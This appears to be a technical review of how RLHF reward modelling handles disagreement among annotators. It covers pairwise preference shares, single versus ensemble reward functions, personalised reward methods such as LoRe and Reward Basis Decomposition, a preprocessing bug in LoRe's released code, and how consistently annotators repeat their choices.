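An ensemble can match every pairwise share exactly and still misrepresent how people rank the responses. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses a-b-c and the other half ranks them c-b-a. In another population, half rank them b-a-c and half rank them c-a-b. The two halves of each population have opposite rankings, so every pair splits evenly in both populations.

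| | Half a-b-c, half c-b-a | Half b-a-c, half c-a-b |
|---|---|---|
| Share on each of the three pairs | 50% | 50% |
| People who like a best | 50% | 0% |
| People who like b best | 0% | 50% |
| People who like c best | 50% | 50% |

The shares don't determine how many different rankings people have, either. With eight responses, an even split on every pair could come from two rankings or from all 40,320. So the size of the smallest matching ensemble is only a lower limit on the number of rankings in the population, and even that assumes each person has one fixed ranking.

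Some tables determine the population. For example, only one set of weights produces the shares of the three-annotator cycle, which lie on the boundary of the linear ordering polytope. But with three or more responses, any table strictly inside the polytope has infinitely many matching ensembles. At least one of them gives some weight to every ranking. Moving a small, equal amount of weight from a ranking and its reverse to a different ranking and its reverse gives another ensemble with the same shares.

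Halpern and colleagues accept this limit in their paper on pairwise calibration. They look for any ensemble that matches the shares and don't try to reconstruct the groups that produced them.

### First choices

The shares do limit how many people can like each response best. In the snack experiment that Si analysed, 84% of people chose KitKat over M&M's and 61% chose it over Fruit Snacks. If each person has a fixed ranking, at most 61% can like KitKat best of the three. At least 45% must, because at most 16% prefer M&M's to it and at most 39% prefer Fruit Snacks to it.

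The ensemble given earlier for these shares has the highest possible figure. Moving 16% of the weight from each of two opposite rankings to two others gives the lowest.

| Ranking | Earlier ensemble | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 58% | 42% |
| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% | 0% |
| Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% | 39% |
| M&M's, KitKat, Fruit Snacks | 0% | 16% |
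| KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 3% | 3% |

In the earlier ensemble, nobody likes M&M's best. In the alternative, 16% do.

This matters when a developer trains a separate language model on each reward function, because each model will mostly produce the answer its reward function scores highest. Suppose half of the population ranks the answers b-a-c and half ranks them c-a-b, but the developer has fitted an ensemble of a-b-c and c-b-a. The calibration error is zero, yet the models produce only a and c. Half of the people like b best, but users can't get it from a slate of the models' answers or by choosing between the models. If the system picks a model at random, half of its answers are a, although a is nobody's favourite.

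Head-to-head testing wouldn't reveal the mistake, because people split evenly on every pair and answers from the wrong ensemble would therefore win exactly as often as answers from the right one.

The same gap exists between prompts, even if each has only two responses. Suppose half of the annotators prefer the longer answer to a cooking question and half prefer the longer answer to a tax question. These shares don't show whether the two halves are the same people. If they are, the population divides into those who like long answers and those who like short ones. If the halves don't overlap, everybody wants a long answer to one question and a short answer to the other.

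### One noisy function or several exact ones

So far, each person has had a fixed ranking. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a single reward function also produces graded shares, because people choose the lower-scoring response some of the time. The formula makes the log-odds of a share, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal to the difference between the two scores. Score differences add up, so log-odds do too:

log-odds of a over c = log-odds of a over b + log-odds of b over c

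If 70% prefer a to b and 70% prefer b to c, the odds are 7 to 3 both times. Multiplying them gives odds of 49 to 9 for a over c, or 84.5%.

One noisy reward function can therefore produce shares of 70%, 70% and 84.5%. If we instead attribute the disagreement to differences between exact reward functions, we need four of them, as we did for the similar Bradley–Terry table earlier.

Any Bradley–Terry table of pairwise shares could come from people with fixed, differing preferences or from people whose answers vary at random. A standard derivation of the formula adds a random amount to each response's score and chooses the response with the higher total. Drawing a random amount for every response produces a ranking of all of them. If each person drew one ranking and kept it for life, the population would have the same shares as one in which people drew a new ranking for every question. Shares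 alone therefore cannot prove that a disagreement is only noise.

They can sometimes show that one Bradley–Terry function isn't enough. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the exact condition. There must be a positive number h for each response such that, for every pair the data compare,

p(a,b) / p(b,a) = h(a) / h(b)

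With eight responses, these numbers provide only seven free quantities, but the table has 28 shares, so most tables fail the test. A table with a majority cycle fails because the odds around the cycle would have to multiply to 1, but they are all above 1. A table with a unanimous pair fails because unanimity would require an infinite difference in scores. The table from the five annotators in the first section also fails, although its majorities form no cycle. The annotators split 60–40 on all three pairs, but 60% for a over b and 60% for b over c would require 69% for a over c.

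Failures like this are hard to detect in small samples. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit to the 60–40 table predicts shares of about 57%, 57% and 63%. On a single prompt, the mismatch would reach two standard errors only with roughly 300 votes per pair, far more than in the datasets that Halpern and colleagues used. When a prompt has only one pair, the condition can fail only if the vote is unanimous.

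Even a clear failure may mean only that the noise has a different form. Suppose everyone ranks the responses a-b-c but picks the lower-ranked one of any pair 40% of the time, however far apart the two are. That also produces a 60–40 split on every pair. Ok and Tserenjigmid study a similar model, in which people "tremble" and miss the best option, and argue that there is no reason to call trembles mistakes once they are frequent. A majority cycle is stronger evidence of real disagreement, because no single ranking can produce one as long as people choose the response they prefer more than half of the time.

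### What a single function learns from a mixed population

Developers usually fit one Bradley–Terry function whether or not the condition holds. With unlimited data, its scores follow the Borda ranking, as in the three-annotator cycle. This is because at the best fit, each response's predicted average share against the others equals its actual average share, and a response with a higher score always has a higher predicted average.

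According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, Ernst Zermelo published that equality in 1929, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, each time assuming that the data followed the formula. Anderson and colleagues stated the result for arbitrary shares in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell applied it to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), where it describes how training combines the preferences of people whose differences the data don't record.

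Borda scores depend on how often each response appears in the data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of people and three responses. One type scores the responses 6, 1 and 4, and the other scores them 3, 9 and 4. When the third response makes up 2% of the sample, the fitted function ranks the second response above the first. At 4%, the order reverses, although nobody's preferences have changed.

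More data doesn't help, because the fit weights each pair by how often it appears. Pukdee and colleagues show that training minimises the weighted average divergence between the actual and predicted shares. Adding many near-copies of one answer has a similar effect to sampling that answer more often.

To see how common such reversals are, Shirali and colleagues estimated how political groups scored the options in 1,519 questions from Pew surveys. Changing how often each option appeared altered the Borda ranking on 306 questions and the top option on 136. In half of the 306 cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough to change the ranking.

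A single function can also favour a compromise that few people feel strongly about. In another example from the same paper, three equally common types of people score summaries by length:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium has the lowest average score, but the fitted function ranks it first because it beats each of the others with 50.3% of the votes. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether strength of feeling should count. If it should, anonymous comparisons aren't enough. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average score from such comparisons.

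The Borda result also assumes that the function can give each response any score. The survey describes a proof that a function restricted to a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one response above a second even when every annotator prefers the second.

### Asking the same question twice

Repeated judgements from the same people can separate noise from lasting disagreement. Ok and Tserenjigmid imagine a politician who tosses a coin each time to decide whether to argue as a republican or a socialist. A parliament with equal numbers of committed republicans and socialists produces the same shares, but its members give the same answer when asked again.

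Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what repeated questions reveal, and add the possibility that some people have no preference and guess because the form requires an answer. A 70% share for a over b could arise in any of these ways:

| Explanation | Two different people disagree | One person gives two different answers | Would choose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
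| Everyone picks a 70% of the time | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| 70% always pick a, 30% always pick b | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% always pick a, 60% have no preference and guess | 42% | 30% | 60% |

Anonymous answers show only the 42%, which is the same in every row. Saravanan and colleagues define the lasting component as the variance in how people lean, on a scale from −1 for always b to 1 for always a. They prove that the gap between how often different people disagree and how often one person disagrees with themselves is exactly half this variance. The gap is zero if everyone has the same lean, however noisy their answers are. Offering a "no preference" option measures the remaining quantity directly.

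If the disagreement is noise, a developer can use one reward function and collect more votes. If it reflects lasting differences in preference, several reward functions or personal weights make sense. If people have no preference, matching their guesses is pointless. Saravanan and colleagues show that no procedure can reliably tell these cases apart from anonymous comparisons alone.

The paper's method assumes that a person's two answers to the same question are independent once that person's lean is accounted for. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it will seem more settled than they are, so the repeated question should come much later or be disguised. The paper tests the method only on simulated answers that satisfy this assumption.

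### Linking two answers from one person

Repeating one question shows how much of a split will last, but not which opinions go together. To show that, the data must link each person's answers to different questions. Suppose we ask everyone in the two populations at the start of this section to compare a with b and then b with c. If the rankings are a-b-c and c-b-a, everyone who prefers a to b also prefers b to c. If they are b-a-c and c-a-b, nobody holds both preferences. The developer needs only a tag that connects the two answers, not the annotator's name.

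With three responses, two linked comparisons per person are enough to recover the share of people with each ranking, because anyone who prefers a to b and b to c must have the ranking a-b-c. With four responses, two linked comparisons are not enough, because the six pairwise shares and the 15 ways to link two comparisons give only 21 numbers, while the weights of the 24 rankings have 23 degrees of freedom.

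Two comparisons can be enough for any number of responses if people's tastes have a simple structure. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) uses the linear model from the previous section, with known features of the responses as the basis. It scales each person's weights so that their squares sum to one, and treats the population as an unknown distribution of weights.

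One comparison per person reveals the average weights but not their spread. If half the people have certain weights and the other half have exactly the opposite ones, every pair splits evenly, so a population divided over length looks the same as one divided over tone.

Two comparisons per person determine the entire distribution. One comparison per person gives the averages of odd powers of the weights, such as w or w³, but not of even powers, such as w², which measure spread. An even power is a product of two odd powers, and two answers from the same person give the average of such a product.

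A single comparison per person also works if people can mark a preference as strong. When a population is divided over length, many people strongly prefer either the long or the short answer, but hardly anyone has a strong preference between two answers that differ only in tone. The plain shares are 50% in both cases. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that response times can also indicate how strongly people feel.

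These theorems assume that the developer can question as many people as needed and can find two responses that differ in any chosen combination of features. Because the scaling gives everyone's weights the same overall size, Ge and colleagues can recover an average from anonymous comparisons. Shirali and colleagues let some people feel more strongly than others, and prove that the average then can't be recovered from such comparisons.

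A developer who has many comparisons from one person can estimate that person's weights directly. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, point out that this takes at least as many varied comparisons as there are features. A model with 4,096 features needs at least 4,096 comparisons per person, and more in practice, because the calculation uses the person's probability of choosing each response, which one answer per pair doesn't reveal.

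### Asking for the best of three

A question with three options can replace knowing which answers came from the same person. If half of a population ranks the options a-b-c and the other half c-b-a, nobody picks b as the best of the three. If the two halves instead rank them b-a-c and c-a-b, half of the people pick b, even though both populations split evenly on every pair.

Chidambaram and colleagues apply a 2012 theorem by Fox and colleagues to show that one such choice per person can determine the whole distribution of weights in a linear model. This requires that the features vary enough across the responses, that the responses people see be unrelated to their tastes, and that extreme weights be rare enough. The theorem also assumes that people's choices contain noise of the Bradley–Terry kind. One choice per person isn't enough to test that assumption, because a population with fixed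 rankings could produce the same choices.

One experiment compared choices among three options with choices between pairs, using simulated users with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each user made one choice, and an algorithm sorted the users into groups and trained a language model for each group. For the two opposite personalities, the best of these models predicted preferences correctly 58% of the time when users had chosen among three options, compared with 52% and 55% when they had chosen between pairs. For the third personality, accuracy was slightly higher with pairs, at 65% compared with 63%. Training on larger datasets with the true personality labels gave 76% and 77% for the opposites, so a third option recovered only a small part of the missing information.

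A developer who only wants to know which of eight responses people like best doesn't need a model of tastes. Annotators can look at all eight and pick their favorite. This takes longer than comparing two, but it measures the first-choice shares directly.

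## How many distinct preferences annotator data reveal

The theorems above limit how many reward functions a population could need. To find out how many a real population needs, researchers take data that record who made each choice, fit a reward function to each person, and test it on that person's held-out choices. If people have lasting differences in taste that the model can represent, each person's function should predict their choices better than a single shared function.

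### LoRe's gains

LoRe, the shared-basis method from the first section, starts from a pretrained reward model that turns each prompt and response into 4,096 features. Each basis function is a weighted sum of these features. Bose and colleagues used validation data to choose the number of basis functions, from 2 to 50, but don't report which number they chose. They compared LoRe with a single Bradley–Terry function trained on the same features.

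| Data | People in training | Comparisons from each | Single function | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 1,000 simulated | 45 | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 20 | 100 | 60.0% | 65.6% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 20 | 150 | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| PRISM | 643 | About 4 | 62.5% | 71.0% |

These accuracies are averages over the people in training and an equal number of new people, for whom LoRe learned only the personal weights.

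The PersonalLLM result is weak evidence about people. Each simulated user's scores are a weighted average of the scores of the dataset's ten reward models, with non-negative weights that sum to one, exactly as LoRe assumes. The comparisons are also easy because each pairs the user's highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. The table shows results for the most varied users, whose scores each nearly match those of one of the ten reward models. When the users were more alike, LoRe's lead fell from 7.4 points to 2.8.

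On Reddit TL;DR, where real workers compared summaries, LoRe's lead over a single reward function halved when each worker supplied 150 comparisons instead of 100, mostly because the single function improved. LoRe may therefore have led partly because it works better with little data, although the results also varied by more than a point between random splits.

Among the datasets of real people, LoRe gained the most on PRISM, which had the least data per person, at about four comparisons each. It reached 71.0% both for people in the training data and for new people.

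### The preprocessing bug

Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's released code formatted the preferred response in each pair as ordinary text but the rejected one as a list in programming notation, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the preferred response from the brackets alone, in both the training and held-out data. When they formatted both responses the same way, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model's.

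They attribute the higher published accuracies to this bug, citing private correspondence with LoRe's authors. A formatting cue would also explain why LoRe did equally well on new people, since the cue doesn't depend on personal taste. But it's unclear how much of the published lead the bug accounts for. A single function trained on the same text could also have used the brackets, yet its published accuracy on PRISM is only 62.5%.

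The code had a second error. LoRe can keep its basis close to the pretrained model's own reward function, but the code extracted the wrong part of the network to do this. Eldagla and colleagues corrected both errors before comparing LoRe with their own method.

### Separating shared and personal weights

Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, divides each person's weights into two parts:

person's weights = population weights + personal deviation

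Suppose the two basis functions measure length and technical detail, and the population weights are 1 and 2. Someone with deviations of −1.5 and 0.2 has weights of −0.5 and 2.2, so they like detail, as the population does, but prefer shorter answers. Training fits the basis, the population weights and all the deviations together, with separate penalties for large population weights and large deviations. Setting every deviation to zero afterwards leaves one reward function for everybody, and the loss of accuracy measures how much the deviations contributed.

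Unlike LoRe's weights, these can be negative, so even one basis function can represent people with opposite tastes. Positive weights on a single function can't do this, because multiplying every score by any positive number leaves the ranking unchanged.

Eldagla and colleagues applied the method to two datasets, Community Alignment and PRISM. Community Alignment comes from a study of 15,000 people in five countries. The researchers sampled 200 people from its English-language data who each had at least 50 usable comparisons. The median for this sample was 225 comparisons per person. PRISM contains feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on prompts that often concern values. The researchers used data from 1,029 of these people and tested the method on a median of 15 comparisons per person.

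The experiment on Community Alignment tested 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20 basis functions, with five random seeds for each. The pretrained reward model predicted 64% of held-out choices, and the new method predicted about 67% regardless of the number of functions. Setting the personal deviations to zero lowered accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points, or about six choices in 9,010, so nearly all of the improvement came from the part of the model that everybody shares.

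With one basis function, a person whose total weight is negative has the reverse of the population's ranking. The total weight was negative in only 13 of 1,000 fits (five for each of 200 people).

LoRe did worse with more basis functions. It nearly matched the pretrained model with one and fell about three points below it with five or more. It predicted 99.5% of the training choices but only 61% of the held-out ones, which means it had largely memorised the training data.

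Two further checks found no personal differences that the main test had missed. Varying or removing the penalty on personal deviations, in case it had been too strong, made no difference. Some people might have supplied too few comparisons to reveal such differences, but there was no gain even for the 37 people with at least 250 each.

The method also did not help with new people. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the basis and the population weights to data from 140 people, then learned only the personal deviations of the other 60.

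| Comparisons from each new person | Population weights only | With personal deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The pretrained model scored 63.8% on the same people, so the shared function carried over to them well. Other tests suggest that the shared function doesn't depend on who supplies the data. When the researchers split 941 people into two groups and fitted a function to each, the first group's function predicted 67.0% of the second group's choices, compared with 67.2% for the second group's own function.

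On PRISM, a person's own function predicted their choices no better than the function of another person chosen at random.

### Could the method have detected personal preferences?

A null result may mean that people hardly differ or that the method can't detect their differences. Eldagla and colleagues planted preferences in two datasets to test whether the method could detect them.

The first was the synthetic dataset of 60 users. A language model wrote 20 responses to each of 60 prompts, designed to be high or low on ten concepts. Each user liked some concepts and disliked others, and all users judged responses from the same pool. Each user had 240 comparisons, about as many as in Community Alignment. One shared function predicted 52% of held-out choices, and each user's own function predicted 91%. Over four random seeds, a user's own function beat another user's by an average of 40 points,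 compared with roughly zero on the real data.

This control is easier than the real task. The planted tastes are weighted sums of the same 4,096 features that the method uses, so the method can represent them. The synthetic users also never make mistakes, and the researchers left out pairs where a user had almost no preference.

The second control used the features of PRISM's real responses. The researchers split the users into two groups and gave each group the opposite preference along one direction in the feature space. With 15 comparisons per person, accuracy rose from 54% without the planted preference to 83% with it. PRISM therefore has enough data per person to reveal a difference of this kind.

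But the planted preference was strong. Even at the weaker of the two reported strengths, it created a gap between two responses equal to half the typical overall distance between them. If the real differences between responses were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, the typical gap along any one direction would be only 1/64 of that distance. They aren't spread evenly, so this is only a rough guide. The controls don't show whether the method would find a much weaker preference, or several weak ones in different directions.

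Average accuracy can also hide a small group. If 5% of people have unusual tastes and personal weights raise accuracy for them by ten points, overall accuracy rises by only half a point.

Finally, the pretrained model may not encode the qualities that people disagree about. Its developers trained it to produce one score for everybody, so training did little to make it encode a quality that half the population likes and the other half dislikes. If the model's features don't encode such a quality, no set of personal weights can recover it.

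### Why other studies find gains

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested LoRe and several other personalised methods. Unlike Eldagla and colleagues, they updated the reward model's network during training, so its features could adapt to differences between people.

On PRISM, they trained on 1,232 people with about 22 comparisons each and tested on 139 others. A single reward function predicted 77.9% of choices. The best personalised method, PReF, which also uses a shared basis, predicted 74.3%, and LoRe predicted 66.0%. Fixed features therefore can't be the only reason personalisation didn't help on PRISM. However, the comparison depends heavily on the baseline. A second version of the single function, which averaged its scores over all the words in a response, predicted only 62.1%, and most of the personalised methods beat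 it.

On Reddit TL;DR, the same researchers trained on comparisons from ten people, about 2,100 from each. The single function scored 73.7%, LoRe 82.6% and PAL 87.0%. PReF, the best personalised method on PRISM, scored lowest here, at 65.3%. Rezk and colleagues describe the preferences in this dataset as simple and binary, which suits models with a few shared dimensions.

PAL is an ideal-point model that places each person at a weighted average of several prototype positions. Variational preference learning (VPL) instead uses a latent variable, a list of numbers that one network computes from a person's past comparisons. A second network uses these numbers when it scores a response.

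In the experiments of Bose and colleagues, PAL and VPL both beat the single reward function on PRISM for people in the training data, PAL by nearly seven points and VPL by less than one. Both did worse than the single function for new people. On TL;DR, PAL's lead fell from 4.5 points to 0.4 when each worker supplied 150 comparisons instead of 100. The preprocessing bug may have affected some of these figures too.

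Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, give each person a small adjustment to the whole network, part of which is common to everyone. On TL;DR, the method correctly predicted 74.7% of choices with an 8-billion-parameter model, 1.4 points more than the best existing algorithm they tested. This comparison doesn't show whether personal reward functions predict choices better than a shared one.

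The gains are clearest for synthetic users, whose tastes the researchers specified. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same linear model as LoRe but allows negative weights. Each synthetic user likes or dislikes each of 13 properties of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs, so there are 8,192 possible users. After ten comparisons from a new user, the model correctly predicted about 70% of that user's choices. A single reward function did worse, and two large language models that saw the same ten examples did no better than chance.

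Barreto and colleagues also tried a simpler approach: they trained a reward model without distinguishing between users, then fitted personal weights to its features. This did no better than using no personal weights. They conclude that such features don't capture how users differ, and the same concern applies to the pretrained features in Reward Basis Decomposition. However, ten comparisons may have been too few.

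In a second experiment, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models in place of users, each representing the group of people whose preferences it had learned. The personalised model matched or beat the single function in most cases. But they used only examples on which at least three of the eight or ten reward models disagreed with the majority, so the result shows that personal weights help on contested pairs, but not how much they help on ordinary data.

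In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) calls the evidence for personalisation mixed and gives a theoretical condition for it to work efficiently. Users' weights must vary enough to cover every direction in the shared basis that could change which response is best for somebody. If nearly all users weight two qualities in the same proportion, a model can learn the combination from their choices but not the two qualities separately. It can then do little to personalise responses for a new user who cares about only one of them. Kang tested the theory only on simulated users.

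Differences in baselines explain part of the disagreement between these studies. A personalised method can beat a pretrained reward model just by learning what the people in a dataset have in common, as Reward Basis Decomposition did. Better baselines are a well-trained single reward function, another person's function, or the same model without its personal part. No personalised method has clearly beaten such a baseline on PRISM since the discovery of the bug. Several have done so on TL;DR, but with only 10 or 20 people in the training data.

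The number of people matters as well as the amount of data from each. Barreto and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much a model's error on new users can exceed its training error. If the number of people is fixed, this bound stays above zero no matter how many comparisons each person makes.

Predicting choices better may not lead to better answers, either. On a third dataset, Rezk and colleagues used personalised reward functions to guide a language model and compared its output with what each user had written. Methods whose reward accuracy differed by 20 points produced almost equally good text.

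### The size of the basis is not a count of tastes

Even when personal weights help, we can't infer how many distinct tastes people have from the best number of basis functions. In Eldagla and colleagues' synthetic data, users' tastes involved ten concepts, but accuracy stopped rising at four basis functions. Barreto and colleagues' model needed at least 32 functions to stay accurate as users' tastes became more varied, although those users cared about only 13 properties.

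The data determine each person's reward function but not the basis functions that make it up, so the individual basis functions don't correspond to particular tastes. Suppose one basis function measures length and the other measures detail. If we replace them with length plus detail and length minus detail, and adjust each person's weights to match, everyone's rewards stay the same.

The stagewise ensembles kept improving up to about six members, while Reward Basis Decomposition did as well with one function as with 20. These results are compatible, partly because they come from different datasets and partly because an ensemble needs several members to match a split that is pure noise, while a single Bradley–Terry function can match it with probabilities.

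### How consistently people repeat their choices

If people often contradict themselves, even a perfect model of each person will make many wrong predictions, and personal weights can improve predictions less. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. A language model had used stored information about the person for only one answer in each pair. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

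| First judgement | Comparisons | Same answer preferred again |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 75 | 68.0% |

A repeat rate of 68% limits any model's accuracy to somewhere between 68% and 80%, depending on how people's inconsistency is spread across the pairs. Suppose people give their usual answer 80% of the time on every pair. Two answers then match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and a model that always predicts each person's usual answer is right 80% of the time. If people instead have firm views on 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, their answers match with probability 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68, and the best possible model is also right only 68% of the time.

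This calculation assumes that a person's two answers are independent apart from the person's lean. It also assumes that everyone who changed their answer switched sides, although some may have moved to "about the same". With only 75 comparisons, the repeat rate is uncertain by about 11 points either way.

If the people in Community Alignment were equally inconsistent, a shared function that predicts 67% of their choices would leave between 1 and 13 percentage points for personal differences to explain. At the lower end, the null result would reflect noise more than shared tastes. The inconsistent scores in PRISM, described earlier, suggest a similar problem there.

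Annotators' consistency also depends on what they are asked. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated the same pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point. Similarity is probably easier to judge consistently than preference, and on a preference scale one point can be the difference between favouring a response and being indifferent.

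The memory study also shows that people can want different answers without having different weights. Its researchers trained a reward function on the clearest preferences, using the same weights for everybody but including each person's stored information as an input. It correctly predicted 72.8% of the choices of people who weren't in the training data. If everybody likes advice that suits their job, a nurse and a builder will prefer different answers to the same question, but one reward function can represent them both if their jobs are part of its input.

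Judging answers on someone else's behalf is hard. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that even trained annotators agreed only moderately about the quality of personalised responses, and recommends that users judge the responses themselves where possible.

### Whether people judge the same pairs

Two people must judge the same pair for a dataset to show directly that they disagree. PRISM's data come from 8,011 live conversations, so participants generally judged answers that nobody else saw. If one person picks the longer of two answers about cooking and another picks the shorter of two answers about tax, they may have different tastes, or they may agree that cooking questions deserve longer answers than tax questions.

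As with one pair per prompt, a single reward function that can score each prompt separately can reproduce every choice in such data, provided each person is consistent. Any estimate above one depends on assumptions about how tastes carry over between prompts, such as that people weight the same few features on every prompt.

Eldagla and colleagues had all the users in their synthetic data judge the same pool of responses, because if each user had judged only responses written for them, one function could have predicted every choice by recognising those responses. The users disagreed on 37% of the distinct pairs. The researchers don't report an equivalent figure for Community Alignment or PRISM.

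Different questions about a population need different data:

| Question | What the data must contain |
|---|---|
| How evenly do people split? | Several people's judgements of the same pair |
| Do the majorities form cycles? | The same, for every pair among at least three responses |
| How many different rankings are there? | Each person's judgements of every pair among the same responses |
| Will a disagreement last? | The same person's judgements of the same pair at different times |

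PersonalLLM meets the first three requirements because ten judges score all eight responses to every prompt, but those judges are reward models. Among the datasets of human choices discussed here, Reddit TL;DR comes closest to combining repeated pairs with a record of who made each choice. It identifies the workers, and the part used in the ensemble experiments has several judges per pair. But it has the largest average majority of the three human datasets in those experiments, which leaves the least disagreement for a second reward function to explain.
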